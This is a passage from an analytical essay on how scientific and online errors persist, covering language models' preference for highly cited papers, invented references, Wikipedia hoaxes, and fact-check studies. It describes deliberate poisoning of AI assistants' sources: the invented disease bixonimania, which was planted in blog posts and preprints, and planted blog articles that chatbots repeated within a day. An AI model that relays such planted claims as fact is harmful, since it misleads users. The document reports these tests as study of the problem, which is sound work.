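Defenders of science can fairly reply that most of these errors fade. Hsiao and Schneider found that authors eventually stopped citing old retracted papers. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) compared retracted papers with similar papers that were not retracted. It found that the most cited retracted papers lost the largest share of their later citations and received more attention when they were retracted. A lead in citations can therefore help correct a claim by attracting people who examine it.

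The best example is Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet*, which linked the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella to autism. The journal retracted it partly in 2004 and fully in 2010. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that 38 percent of the works citing Wakefield's paper between 2005 and 2010 noted the partial retraction. Between 2011 and 2018, 72 percent noted the partial or full retraction, and in 2018 alone 54 of 61 works did. GPT-4o-mini was likewise most careful with famous disputes. Its answers consistently cast doubt on only five of the 61 retracted claims, and three of those were about COVID-19.

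Few papers get this kind of publicity, and it takes years. Chauhan (2026, *Dead Science Walking*) argues that AI systems that propose and test hypotheses could produce thousands of results from a flawed literature before replications and retractions correct it. The argument is plausible, but the paper's estimate that such a system more than doubles the literature's bias toward positive results is the product of three assumed factors and was not measured in a real system.

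Retracting the opioid letter would not have fixed the main error, which was in the papers that cited it. In 2007 the maker of OxyContin and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. The journal added an editor's note to the 37-year-old letter only in 2017, when it published Leung and colleagues' count. By then Jick had come to regret how people had used the letter, as WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* reports.

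The evidence against the beta-amyloid claim had been in print since about 1995. Greenberg weakened the claim by showing how rarely authors had cited that evidence. His count ends two years before he published it, so it can't show whether authors began citing the evidence more often after his paper appeared.

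## Which papers language models recommend

Greenberg's network records choices that researchers made for themselves. Many researchers now ask a language model which papers to cite. If the model tends to suggest papers that already have many citations, and researchers accept its suggestions, an early paper's citation lead could grow faster than it would from human habits alone. This tendency is well documented in models, but there is much less evidence that researchers follow the suggestions or that the suggestions have changed the literature.

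### Reference lists from memory

Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each of 10,000 papers published in leading journals between 1999 and 2021. For each paper, they asked for as many relevant references as it had. The model could not search, so it had to rely on its training. It favored well-known work, and the same group had found a similar preference in an earlier study that asked models to fill in the citations within a paper's text.

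GPT-4o returned about 274,500 references, and 43 percent of them matched entries in a large database of publications. GPT-4o probably made up most of the others, though the strict matching rules may have missed some real papers. The share that existed was higher in the humanities and social sciences than in the natural sciences.

The suggested references that existed had more citations than the papers' own references in every field. About 90 percent of these suggestions were among the most cited tenth of papers from their field and year. More than 60 percent were in the top 1 percent, over twice the share among the papers' own references. The gap remained when the researchers compared the suggestions with only the most cited of each paper's own references.

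GPT-4o's suggestions and the real references had the same median publication year, but GPT-4o suggested fewer papers from before 2000 and from the most recent years. Its suggestions had shorter titles and typically one to three authors, compared with two to six for the real references. *Cell*, *JAMA* and *Circulation* were among the ten most frequent journals in GPT-4o's suggestions but not in the real references, where the top ten included the less selective *PLOS ONE*.

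GPT-4o's suggestions were about as close to each paper's subject as the paper's real references were, so the model was not simply listing famous papers. Only 9 percent of the suggested papers that exist appeared in the paper's own reference list, so it was not reciting those lists either. But 29 percent of them were suggested for more than one paper. Mobini, Holst and colleagues found in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased* that the citation links among GPT-4o's suggestions closely resemble those among human references, so an editor could not easily use those links to spot a list GPT-4o had written.

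GPT-4o is now an old model, and these results are history. Its rate of invention in particular is a poor guide to current assistants.

### Why training favors famous papers

A paper's title appears in the training text wherever another paper cites it, so the model has many more chances to learn the exact title of a famous paper than of an obscure one. Algaba and colleagues point to this uneven coverage and add that long titles and author lists are harder to reproduce without error. A model that has only partly learned an obscure title may produce one that matches no real paper. Excluding these suggestions as inventions raises the average citation count of the rest. Part of the measured preference for highly cited papers therefore comes from errors in reproducing obscure titles, and a larger model may make fewer of them. *Galactica* (2022) describes a model trained on scientific text, whose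 larger versions produced citations closer to the real distribution.

A model that suggested papers exactly in proportion to their citations would reproduce preferential attachment, with a reinforcement exponent of 1. Forgetting rare titles pushes the exponent higher, and the way a model selects its words can also raise it. Many assistants have a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises the probability of each next word to the power 1/*T* before the program picks one. If training has made one of two papers nine times as likely as the other, the model suggests the likelier paper 90 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 96 percent at 0.7, and 99 percent at 0.5. This calculation is approximate for a real model, which builds a title piece by piece.

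The effect on the literature also depends on how many suggestions authors accept. Take two equally good papers, one of which has a share *x* of their combined citations. Suppose authors copy a proportion *a* of their references from a model with an exponent of 2, and choose the rest in proportion to existing citations. The next citation goes to the first paper with probability

(1 − *a*)*x* + *a* × *x*² / (*x*² + (1 − *x*)²).

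This is greater than *x* whenever the first paper is ahead, however small *a* is. Accepting even a few suggestions therefore has the effect of an exponent above 1, and the lead tends to grow, though the speed varies greatly. The table shows how much the two papers' combined citations must grow, on average, for the leader's share to rise from 60 to 70 percent.

| References copied from the model | Growth in combined citations |
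|---|---|
| All | 2.3-fold |
| Half | 5-fold |
| A quarter | 27-fold |
| A tenth | About 3,900-fold |

Few papers' citations grow 3,900-fold. If authors took only a tenth of their references from models, even a strong preference for famous papers would hardly change which of these two papers has more citations, or by how much.

### Newer models

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, ran a similar test on more recent models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They removed nearly 64,000 sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers at three 2025 conferences on language technology. Given the sentences around each gap, six models each wrote a replacement with the same number of references. All the papers appeared after the models' training ended, so no model could have memorized the missing sentences.

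Made-up references were less common than in the GPT-4o study, although the two tasks differ. The researchers found 82 percent of DeepSeek's references and 70 percent of GPT-5.1's in a publications database, compared with 87 percent of the authors' own.

The models still preferred famous papers, but the strength of the preference depended on the purpose of the citation. When citing work to support a statement, GPT-5.1 chose papers with 3.6 times as many citations as those authors chose, and DeepSeek chose papers with 4.5 times as many. The gap was much smaller when the sentence contrasted the cited work with the author's own, and two of the six models then chose less-cited papers than authors did. But all six models chose papers for these contrasts that were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones authors chose. This difference persisted among papers old enough for every model to know, so training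 cutoffs don't explain it.

The models also wrote fewer contrasting sentences, between 11 and 17 percent of the total, compared with 19 percent for the authors. Where an author had drawn a contrast, the models wrote a supporting sentence instead in 13 to 31 percent of cases. This is more worrying than the preference for famous papers because it could help errors survive. A paper that corrects a mistake is usually newer than the one it corrects, and an author who cites both has to say that they disagree. Authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7 to 10 percent of cases, and the models did so in fewer than 2 percent. This difference might help corrections, since a model's suggestions could bring outside evidence to a group that mostly cites its own members and collaborators.

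Memory cannot explain a model's preference among papers it has been given. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for such a preference in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, using 120 real papers on one machine learning topic, each with 50 to 500 citations. In each of 120 writing tasks, a model received 30 of these papers at random and could cite at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts.

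Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave between 23 and 30 percent of their citations to the twelve papers they cited most, compared with the 15.6 percent expected if they had chosen at random. Each paper appeared in about thirty tasks, but every model had at least two papers it never cited, and one model had twenty. Eight human experts completed 53 of the same tasks and showed no comparable preference as a group, although one of them did 41 of the 53.

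Models from three companies favored largely the same papers, so even the best mixture of models kept 55 percent of the excess concentration. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models had learned the field's citation habits or responded to the same features of how abstracts are written. If they had learned the habits, hiding the citation counts would not have removed the counts' influence, because the models had already picked it up in training. When the researchers set no limit on references, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and the concentration disappeared, so the preference has an effect only when the number of references is limited.

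Alemohammad and colleagues then had eight of the models write new papers for the pool in each round. By the last round, the 120 original papers made up about 8 percent of the pool but received nearly 16 percent of the citations. The original papers kept an advantage because of something in their titles and abstracts. This was not a rich-get-richer process, because the program still drew papers at random, regardless of how often they had been cited.

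### Assistants that search

Most assistants can now search before they suggest a paper. Search can supply real papers that the model could not have named from its training alone, but the model still selects among them. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search, its uncritical tone barely changed. That comparison concerned tone, so the effect of search on the preference for much-cited papers is less certain.

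"Deep research" agents, which run many searches and then write a report, also miss much of the literature that experts use. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven agents found 21 percent of the papers that experts had cited, and the best of three newer agents found 25 percent. But human reference lists are an imperfect standard. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) shows that authors regularly cite papers for reasons unrelated to the papers' topics, for example to credit software.

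*Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* also describes an agent that starts from a few search results and follows citation links to further papers. The agent found about ten times as many of the listed papers as an ordinary search. More of these links lead to papers with many citations, so this method may bring back popularity bias even if the language model has none.

Different agents at least return different papers. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) ran the deep-research tools of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini three times each on one question. The nine reports cited 157 papers, only three of which appeared in all nine. Alemohammad and colleagues found much closer agreement between models, but their models chose from the same 30 papers. With live search, each tool first assembles its own list, which may spread citations more widely.

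### What authors accept

No database records which references came from a model, but the number of invented ones can be estimated from references that match no known publication. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the study counted only the increase over the rate before language models came into wide use. By August 2025 the increase was between 0.2 and 0.4 percent of references in three of the archives and 1.9 percent in SSRN, a collection of working papers mainly in the social sciences. For 2025 as a whole, the study estimates about 147,000 invented references. Most were scattered among real ones, which suggests that authors accepted a few suggestions without looking them up. In a sample of biology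 preprints, 85 percent of the invented references were still there after journal publication.

Dividing the share of invented references by the rate at which models invent them gives a rough estimate of the share of all references that came from models. On arXiv, the archive for physics, mathematics and computer science, the share of invented references rose by 0.39 percentage points. If models invented a fifth of their suggestions, near the bottom of the range that Zhao and colleagues cite from experiments, about 2 percent of references would have come from models. If they invented one in fifty, as might be possible with good search, about 20 percent would have. Both figures would be higher if authors removed some of the inventions before posting. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether models supply enough references to matter.

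Zhao and colleagues also examined the real references in papers that contained invented ones. These references favored prominent authors more than those in similar papers from the same month and subfield, as one would expect if a language model had suggested some of them. Zhao and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Inexperience could also explain the pattern, since people who cite nonexistent papers tend to have published much less than their peers, and newcomers may rely more on well-known authors even without a model.

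### What AI users read and cite

If authors were adopting the models' preference on a large scale, AI users should cite famous papers more than they used to. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2025) found a small change in the opposite direction. One of its analyses used 246 million views and downloads of papers on arXiv to compare visitors who came through Bing with those who came through Google, before and after Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing in February 2023. Relative to Google's visitors, Bing's opened books 26 percent more often after the launch, and the works they read were about two months newer and had fewer citations.

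This comparison covers everyone who came from Bing, whether or not they had used the chatbot, and the launch may have drawn new kinds of users to the site. It also tests a model that searched the web, whereas Algaba and colleagues tested one that could not, so the two results are compatible.

Kusumegi and colleagues analyzed 101.6 million citations in preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They treated an author as an AI user from the first abstract whose wording resembled a language model's, and compared the author's references before and after that abstract with those of similar non-users. AI users became 12 percent more likely to cite books. The works they cited were 0.38 years newer and had 2.3 percent fewer citations. Newer works have had less time to collect citations, so the age difference alone might account for the 2.3 percent. The study is good evidence against a large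 shift toward highly cited papers in this period, but only weak evidence of a shift away from them.

One of the researchers, Mathijs de Vaan, told the American Institute of Chemical Engineers for *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that they evaluated only references they could confirm as real. Kusumegi and colleagues also caution that their results don't establish cause and effect. Authors choose when to adopt AI, and may do so as they start a new project with a different literature. Abstracts are also an imperfect indicator of AI use, and the data end before reasoning models and deep-research agents became available.

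### Narrower topics, broader references

A 2026 *Nature* study seems to contradict this result. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A program identified about 311,000 that used AI, based on their titles and abstracts. They mapped the papers as points, with similar papers close together, and measured how widely random batches spread. Batches of papers that used AI spread 4.63 percent less widely than other batches. Citations to papers that used AI were also more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754, compared with 0.690 for other papers.

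In this study, "AI use" means using AI as a research method, such as training a neural network to predict a protein's structure. That includes decades of work from before ChatGPT, and a chemist who used such a method may have found every reference without AI. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing mainly to AI methods working best on topics that already have plenty of data. The Gini figures measure how unevenly other authors cite papers that used AI, not which papers a language model recommends. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish that AI caused these differences.

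Two studies found that papers have cited more broadly since ChatGPT's release. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. By 2025, 37.4 percent of their references came from outside the citing paper's field, 6 percent more than expected from the earlier trend. Papers were also spread more evenly over research topics after 2022. Scientists whose writing showed stronger signs of AI already worked across more fields before 2023, and the difference then widened. AI may have helped them branch out, but scientists who were branching out anyway may also have adopted it more readily.

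Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, compared 69,209 papers in health informatics. Those that appeared to be written with AI help had longer reference lists covering a wider range of topics, although their own subjects were narrower. A program classified the papers by the style of their abstracts, so the comparison doesn't show whether AI helped with literature searches or with English.

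Broader references could still be concentrated on fewer papers, because an author who enters an unfamiliar field may cite only its best-known papers. None of these studies tested for this, which would require measuring how unequally each year's references are spread over earlier papers, before and after 2022, and adjusting for the growing number of papers.

The evidence is therefore consistent with models having a strong preference that has had little effect on the literature so far, because authors choose most references themselves or find them through search. This could change quickly if authors let agents compile whole reference lists. In the two-paper example, if models supply half of the references instead of a tenth, the growth needed for the same gain falls from about 3,900-fold to 5-fold.

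## False facts that acquired sources: Wikipedia hoaxes and an invented disease

Anyone who looks up a reference that a language model invented can find out that it doesn't exist. A false fact with real sources is harder to detect, because the sources do contain the claim. Sometimes their writers took the claim from the same article that now cites them. Wikipedia's editors dealt with this problem long before AI assistants existed. They can sometimes prove where a claim began, because the site keeps a dated copy of nearly every edit.

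### How the coati became an aardvark

The coati is a long-nosed relative of the raccoon. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited the English Wikipedia article on coatis to say that the animal is also called a "Brazilian aardvark". He and his brother had seen coatis on a trip to Brazil and mistaken them for aardvarks. He gave no source for the name, which nobody used.

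Eric Randall told the story in *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* (*The New Yorker*, 2014). The name stayed in the Wikipedia article, and within about a year it was on hundreds of other websites. The *Independent*, the *Daily Mail* and a book from the University of Chicago later used it. By 2014 the Wikipedia article cited a 2010 *Telegraph* article for the name. Randall found no use of the name before Breves's edit, so the *Telegraph* had almost certainly taken it from Wikipedia, either directly or through a site that copied it.

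This is circular citation, in which a claim is cited to a source that took it, directly or indirectly, from the place now citing it. The cartoonist Randall Munroe called the process "citogenesis" in 2011. Only the first step broke Wikipedia's rules. An editor who finds an unsourced statement is supposed to look for a published source, and a national newspaper normally counts as a good one. The footnote made the claim look better supported, although nobody had produced new evidence for it.

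News articles are weaker evidence for a claim when journalists copy it from Wikipedia. Suppose a reader thinks a nickname on Wikipedia has a 50 percent chance of being real. If journalists check such names and print 90 percent of the real ones and 10 percent of the false ones, seeing the name in print should raise the reader's confidence to 90 percent. If half of the journalists instead copy whatever Wikipedia has, 95 percent of the real names and 55 percent of the false ones get into print, and the reader's confidence should rise only to 63 percent. If every journalist copies, it should stay at 50 percent.

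Comparing dates is the best defense against circular sourcing. A source published before the claim entered Wikipedia can't have copied it from there, while a later one might have. Nicknames are a slightly odd case because, unlike a date of birth, an invented nickname becomes real if enough people use it. A writer who reported in 2014 that some people call the coati a Brazilian aardvark would have been correct, because the name Breves made up had come into use by then.

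### How long Wikipedia hoaxes last

Breves added a few words to a genuine article. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) examined whole articles about people, things and events that never existed. Editors had flagged more than 20,000 of these as hoaxes. Volunteers routinely check new pages, and editors caught about 90 percent of the hoaxes within an hour of that check. Roughly 1 percent, or about one in ten of those that got through the first hour, lasted more than a year. Most hoaxes had few readers and few links from other websites, and the minority that lasted caused most of the harm.

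Kumar and colleagues compared surviving hoaxes with genuine articles and with hoaxes that failed quickly. The survivors tended to have more text than genuine new articles but fewer links to other Wikipedia pages, and the pages they linked to were less related to one another. Other articles had seldom mentioned the subject before the hoax appeared, and when they had, the hoaxer or an anonymous editor had often added the mention. The hoaxers had newer accounts and less editing experience than people who wrote genuine articles.

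Most of these signs are invisible to someone who just reads the page. In the researchers' test, people shown a hoax beside a genuine article picked out the hoax 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A program that also used the links and the creator's history was right 86 percent of the time. People were most easily fooled when the hoax was long and tidy.

These figures cover only hoaxes that somebody found, so the true share that survive for a long time must be higher. One of the longest-lasting known hoaxes was an article on Jar'Edo Wens, a supposed Aboriginal Australian god, which stayed on Wikipedia from 2005 to 2015. By the time editors deleted it, the name had appeared in a book about religion.

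Errors on Wikipedia can now also reach readers through chatbots. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* audited six chatbots' answers to questions about the news and found that they cited English Wikipedia more than any other source. English Wikipedia was among the three most-cited sites for all six regions in the study, five of which have BBC news services in languages other than English.

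### A disease invented for a test

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, teaches students how developers build language models. She wanted an example of a claim she could trace from a few scattered mentions on the web to a chatbot's answer. She and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens discolors the skin around the eyes. Even the name should make a doctor suspicious, since "mania" is a psychiatric term.

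The first mention of the disease was a blog post on the website Medium on March 16, 2024, and a second post followed. On April 26 the team put a paper about detecting the disease on Preprints.org, a server for studies that other scientists have not yet reviewed. A second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), appeared there on May 6 and described a clinical trial. The lead author of both papers was Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates roughly as "lying loser".

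The second paper has the structure and tone of a real trial report, but the signs of fabrication are hard to miss. Its title includes the phrase "an RCT with an r-BS design". The participants are described as "fifty made-up individuals" and later as "very made-up participants". The listed funders are the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and the University of Fellowship of the Ring. A specialist would also notice subtler mistakes. The trial's "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometers, which are mostly green, yellow and red, and some patients have skin types Q and Z, on a scale that runs from I to VI.

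The reference list is a more serious deception. Three of its nine entries name bixonimania in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, a year before the team made up the disease. A reader who skimmed the list would think a small literature on the disease already existed.

AI assistants repeated the claim almost at once. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, drawing on Chris Stokel-Walker's April 2026 report in *Nature*, gives examples from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

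Osmanovic Thunström describes the project mainly as a lesson about training data, but these answers came within about six weeks of the first blog post. Developers usually need months to train and release a model, so the assistants that answered earliest probably found the pages by searching the web or relied on the wording of the question. Some of the test questions asked about bixonimania by name, which implies that it exists. Others mentioned only discolored eyelids and blue light, and answers to those are better evidence that an assistant drew on the planted pages.

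The planted pages' influence depended on the question. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that a chatbot given only the symptoms first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. It suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. Thousands of pages discuss red eyelids, and the invented disease ranked far below the real ones. Only the team's pages discussed bixonimania, so a chatbot asked about it by name had nothing else to draw on.

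### The invented disease in a medical journal

In November 2024 the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, in which Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM) at a hospital in India. They found that patients with more severe dark circles spent more time in front of screens. In discussing this result, they wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited one of the preprints.

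This is an example of what Greenberg called invention. The new article contained no evidence about bixonimania, but an assistant that searched for the disease could now find it in a reviewed medical journal. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that the citation made language models more likely to treat the condition as real. That is plausible, since it is sensible for a ranker to favor journals over blogs, but she gave no before-and-after figures.

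It isn't known how the reference got into the article, or whether an AI assistant suggested it. If one did, the claim passed from the planted page to an assistant, then to the journal, and then back to assistants. If the authors found the preprint themselves, they evidently didn't read it closely.

*Cureus* retracted the article on March 30, 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. According to the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editors lost confidence in the work because it included three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. The notice identifies no error in the patient data, and the authors disagreed with the decision.

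*Nature* published its report on April 7. Three days later, Preprints.org withdrew the trial paper, which had been online for 23 months. The withdrawal notice, *Withdrawn* (2024), cites "fabricated and non-authentic content". After the report appeared, several AI systems began to answer correctly that researchers had made up the disease.

That correction had unusual advantages. The hoax made a good story, so *Nature*, *Scientific American* and *Smithsonian* covered it, and bixonimania now has a Wikipedia article that describes the experiment. These pages competed with only a handful of older ones and used the exact word that a curious person would search for. Few people had any interest in defending the disease. An ordinary mistake in an obscure preprint would get none of this attention.

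### Questions that almost no page answers

Bixonimania was a data void, because almost no other pages existed to contradict the planted ones. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" in 2018. *Data Voids*, which he wrote with the researcher danah boyd, describes several ways one can arise. Breaking news creates a void when people suddenly search for a place that hardly anyone had written about, as happened with Sutherland Springs, Texas, after a mass shooting there in 2017. Others form around words that have fallen out of use. A group can also create a void on purpose, by coining a term, writing the first pages about it and then encouraging people to look it up. Osmanovic Thunström's team did much the same with bixonimania, but did not encourage people to search for it.

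The effect of a few false pages falls quickly as accurate ones accumulate. Suppose an assistant picks three pages at random and repeats what most of them state. If the web holds two false pages and *n* accurate ones on a question, both false pages end up among the three with probability

6 / ((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)).

With one accurate page, the assistant always gives the false answer. With four, it does so 20 percent of the time, and with ten, less than 5 percent. Real rankers don't choose pages at random, but the calculation explains why two false pages can determine the answer when there are few accurate pages and rarely affect it when there are many.

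When search results are few or mostly irrelevant, the reader has some warning of a void. An assistant's answer looks much the same whether it rests on two pages or two thousand. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), developers gave chatbots access to the web and had them decline fewer prompts in the year after August 2024. These changes made the chatbots more useful for some questions, but over the same period the rate at which they repeated false claims doubled in tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources.

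Two people tested how little it takes to get AI tools to repeat a false claim. In January 2026 Lily Ray, a consultant who advises companies on how to rank well in search engines, posted an AI-written article on her own blog about a Google search update that never happened. The article said Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". As she recounts in *The AI Slop Loop*, Google's AI Overviews repeated the story within 24 hours, with her site as the only source, and connected the pizza detail to the feature's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT also picked up the story but warned that it did not match Google's official announcements.

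Ray's site had a strong reputation in her field, which may have helped. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain then tried the same thing on a personal website with hardly any visitors, publishing an article that ranked him the best hot dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT had repeated the claim, though Anthropic's Claude did not. Google replied that data voids can lower the quality of results and that it was working to keep AI Overviews from appearing in such cases.

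Google is right that almost nobody would ask about journalists and hot dogs, but Fortunato and colleagues found that search engines receive enormous numbers of narrow questions. A void does the most harm when people have a practical reason to ask, such as when they look up the name of an unfamiliar disease or a rumor about a change that could make a company lose its customers.

### The Google update that never happened

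Ray planted her January article because she had already come across a similar falsehood that nobody seems to have planted. In the autumn of 2025, after a few days at a conference, she asked the AI search service Perplexity for news about her field. The answer described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" that rewarded "deeper expertise". Ray knew at once that this was wrong, because Google hadn't named its core updates for years and her clients and colleagues would have sent her many messages about a real one.

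Perplexity cited two pages from marketing agencies' blogs, and Ray judged both to be AI-written. She thinks an AI made up the detail in one article, websites with automated publishing copied it, and other sites copied them. Perplexity could then find several pages that seemed to agree. Ray calls this a working theory, and she did not trace which page came first or how many there were. The pages could also have had a different common source, such as a garbled report of a real Google feature called Perspectives.

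Ray posted about the mistake soon after she found it, and Perplexity's chief executive saw the post and alerted his head of search. Months later, by her account, ChatGPT and Google's AI services still described the update as real and explained how it had changed the rankings. One model apparently had access to evidence that the update had not occurred, but didn't use it until she challenged its answer.

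Errors of this kind are hard to correct because people rarely write about things that did not happen. The agency blogs matched the question word for word. Google's published list of ranking updates has no entry for a Perspectives update in September 2025, but a search cannot match a missing entry. An assistant has to know that the list is meant to be complete and then notice that the update is not on it.

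Some newer systems look for better evidence. When Ray asked a paid version of ChatGPT about a real update in March 2026, it went through six rounds of reasoning and limited some of its searches to the pages of two specialists in the subject. She considered its answers clearly better than those of the free version, which most people use. Choosing sources for their expertise helps a system judge quality even when careless pages outnumber careful ones.

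### Wikipedias filled by machine translation

Some languages have little online information on almost any subject. Wikipedia has editions in more than 300 languages, and many have only a few active editors. *How AI and Wikipedia Have Sent Vulnerable Languages into a Doom Spiral* (Judah, 2025) describes how people used machine translation to fill editions in languages they could not speak. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that between 40 and 60 percent of the articles were uncorrected machine translations.

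The Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia had about 1,500 articles when Kenneth Wehr, a German who had taught himself the language, took charge of it. He found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of them. One article gave the population of Canada as 41. Wehr deleted most of the articles and eventually asked the Wikimedia Foundation's volunteers to close the edition, which they agreed to do in 2025.

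Wrong population figures are a smaller problem than bad translations, since a reader can find Canada's population elsewhere. Developers of translation systems need large amounts of text in each language, and for a language with few speakers online, Wikipedia may be one of the biggest collections available. A system trained on bad translations learns words and grammar that no speaker uses. Someone then uses it to write more Wikipedia articles, and developers train the next system on those.

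In *A Shocking Amount of the Web Is Machine Translated*, Thompson and colleagues (2024) found signs that this could happen well beyond Wikipedia. They matched billions of sentences from the web with their translations. Text that existed in many languages tended to be low quality and was probably machine translated, and it made up a large share of the web text in less common languages. Neither they nor Judah traced an error from a translated page into a later translation system. Each step of the loop is well documented or very likely, but nobody has measured how much the errors grow from one round to the next.

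Assistants partly avoid bad local pages by relying on English ones. Stanford HAI's audit found that the chatbots often used English-language sources even for questions about news in other languages. This can keep their facts accurate, but a model can't learn from English pages how Greenlandic speakers form a sentence. Fluent speakers have to correct errors in the language itself, and few of them may have the time. Wehr's solution was to remove the bad text from Wikipedia, but that does not remove it from the training datasets developers had already made.

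### Before and after a fact check

An error may last only because nobody has contested it, as bixonimania did for two years. The preprint itself contained evidence against the disease, but no other page disputed it, and several assistants changed their answers once other pages did. Other errors survive a published correction, and only these meet the definition of lock-in. The Perspectives update may be an example, although a few posts by one consultant are a weak correction. Telling the two kinds of error apart requires asking the same question before and after a correction appears.

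Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok about false claims circulating online, both before and after it published its own article on each claim. Most of the claims concerned news events, and many involved AI-generated images or old videos with false captions. Full Fact reported 39 major errors, several of which involved more than one model. Thirty-three occurred before the fact check was published and six occurred afterwards. Five of those six repeated earlier errors.

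So about 85 percent of the errors did not recur once a correction was available. The table shows four of the five errors that persisted. In three of these, at least one model that made the error before the fact check did not repeat it afterwards.

| False claim | Models that repeated it before the fact check | Models that repeated it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-generated picture of Earth came from the Artemis II mission | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
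| A video of a September 2025 march showed one in May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| A fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant was real | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok |
| An AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest was real | Grok | Grok |

Full Fact's article may not have caused the improvement, since other news organizations may have debunked the same claims in the meantime. Assistants' answers also vary, so some errors would have disappeared on a second try without any correction. If a model gives a wrong answer half the time, about half of the errors caught in the first round will be missing from the second. A comparison group of false claims that nobody had yet corrected would have separated these effects. Full Fact also didn't say how many claims it tested, so its counts can't be turned into an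 error rate.

All five persistent errors concerned pictures or videos. A search can match a written false claim to the article that corrects it because the two share words. To find the right fact check for a picture, an assistant has to recognize the picture or describe it in terms similar to the fact-checker's. This may be why the errors persisted despite the corrections, although Full Fact's counts don't test this explanation.

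Research on written claims suggests that models use a correction well once they have it. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which models rated political statements that the American site PolitiFact had already checked. When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, their average score rose from 0.27 to 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The test was generous, because the summaries came from the same organization whose verdicts the models had to match. The result still suggests that models usually have more trouble finding a correction than understanding it.

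Assistants have also done fairly well with recent propaganda, which fact-checkers tend to contest quickly. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

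Outdated facts may be harder to correct than outright falsehoods. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. None of the chatbots repeated the central falsehoods behind some of the more sensitive political questions, but they sometimes presented old policies and figures as current. The one new error in Full Fact's second round was Grok's statement that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, which had been true until January 2026. Fact-checkers have little reason to debunk an old page that was accurate when it was written, so it can stay in an assistant's search results without a warning.

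## Sources that AI assistants kept and dropped: Grokipedia and Reddit

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by an AI model, apparently went about five months without a revision in 2026, and the company behind it made no announcement. People kept posting on Reddit, a discussion site with a huge archive of conversations, but its share of ChatGPT's citations dropped sharply in 2025 and apparently again in 2026. Grokipedia's case tests whether a source can keep its standing after its corrections stop, and Reddit's tests whether a leading source can lose its standing for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

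### A new encyclopedia based on an old one

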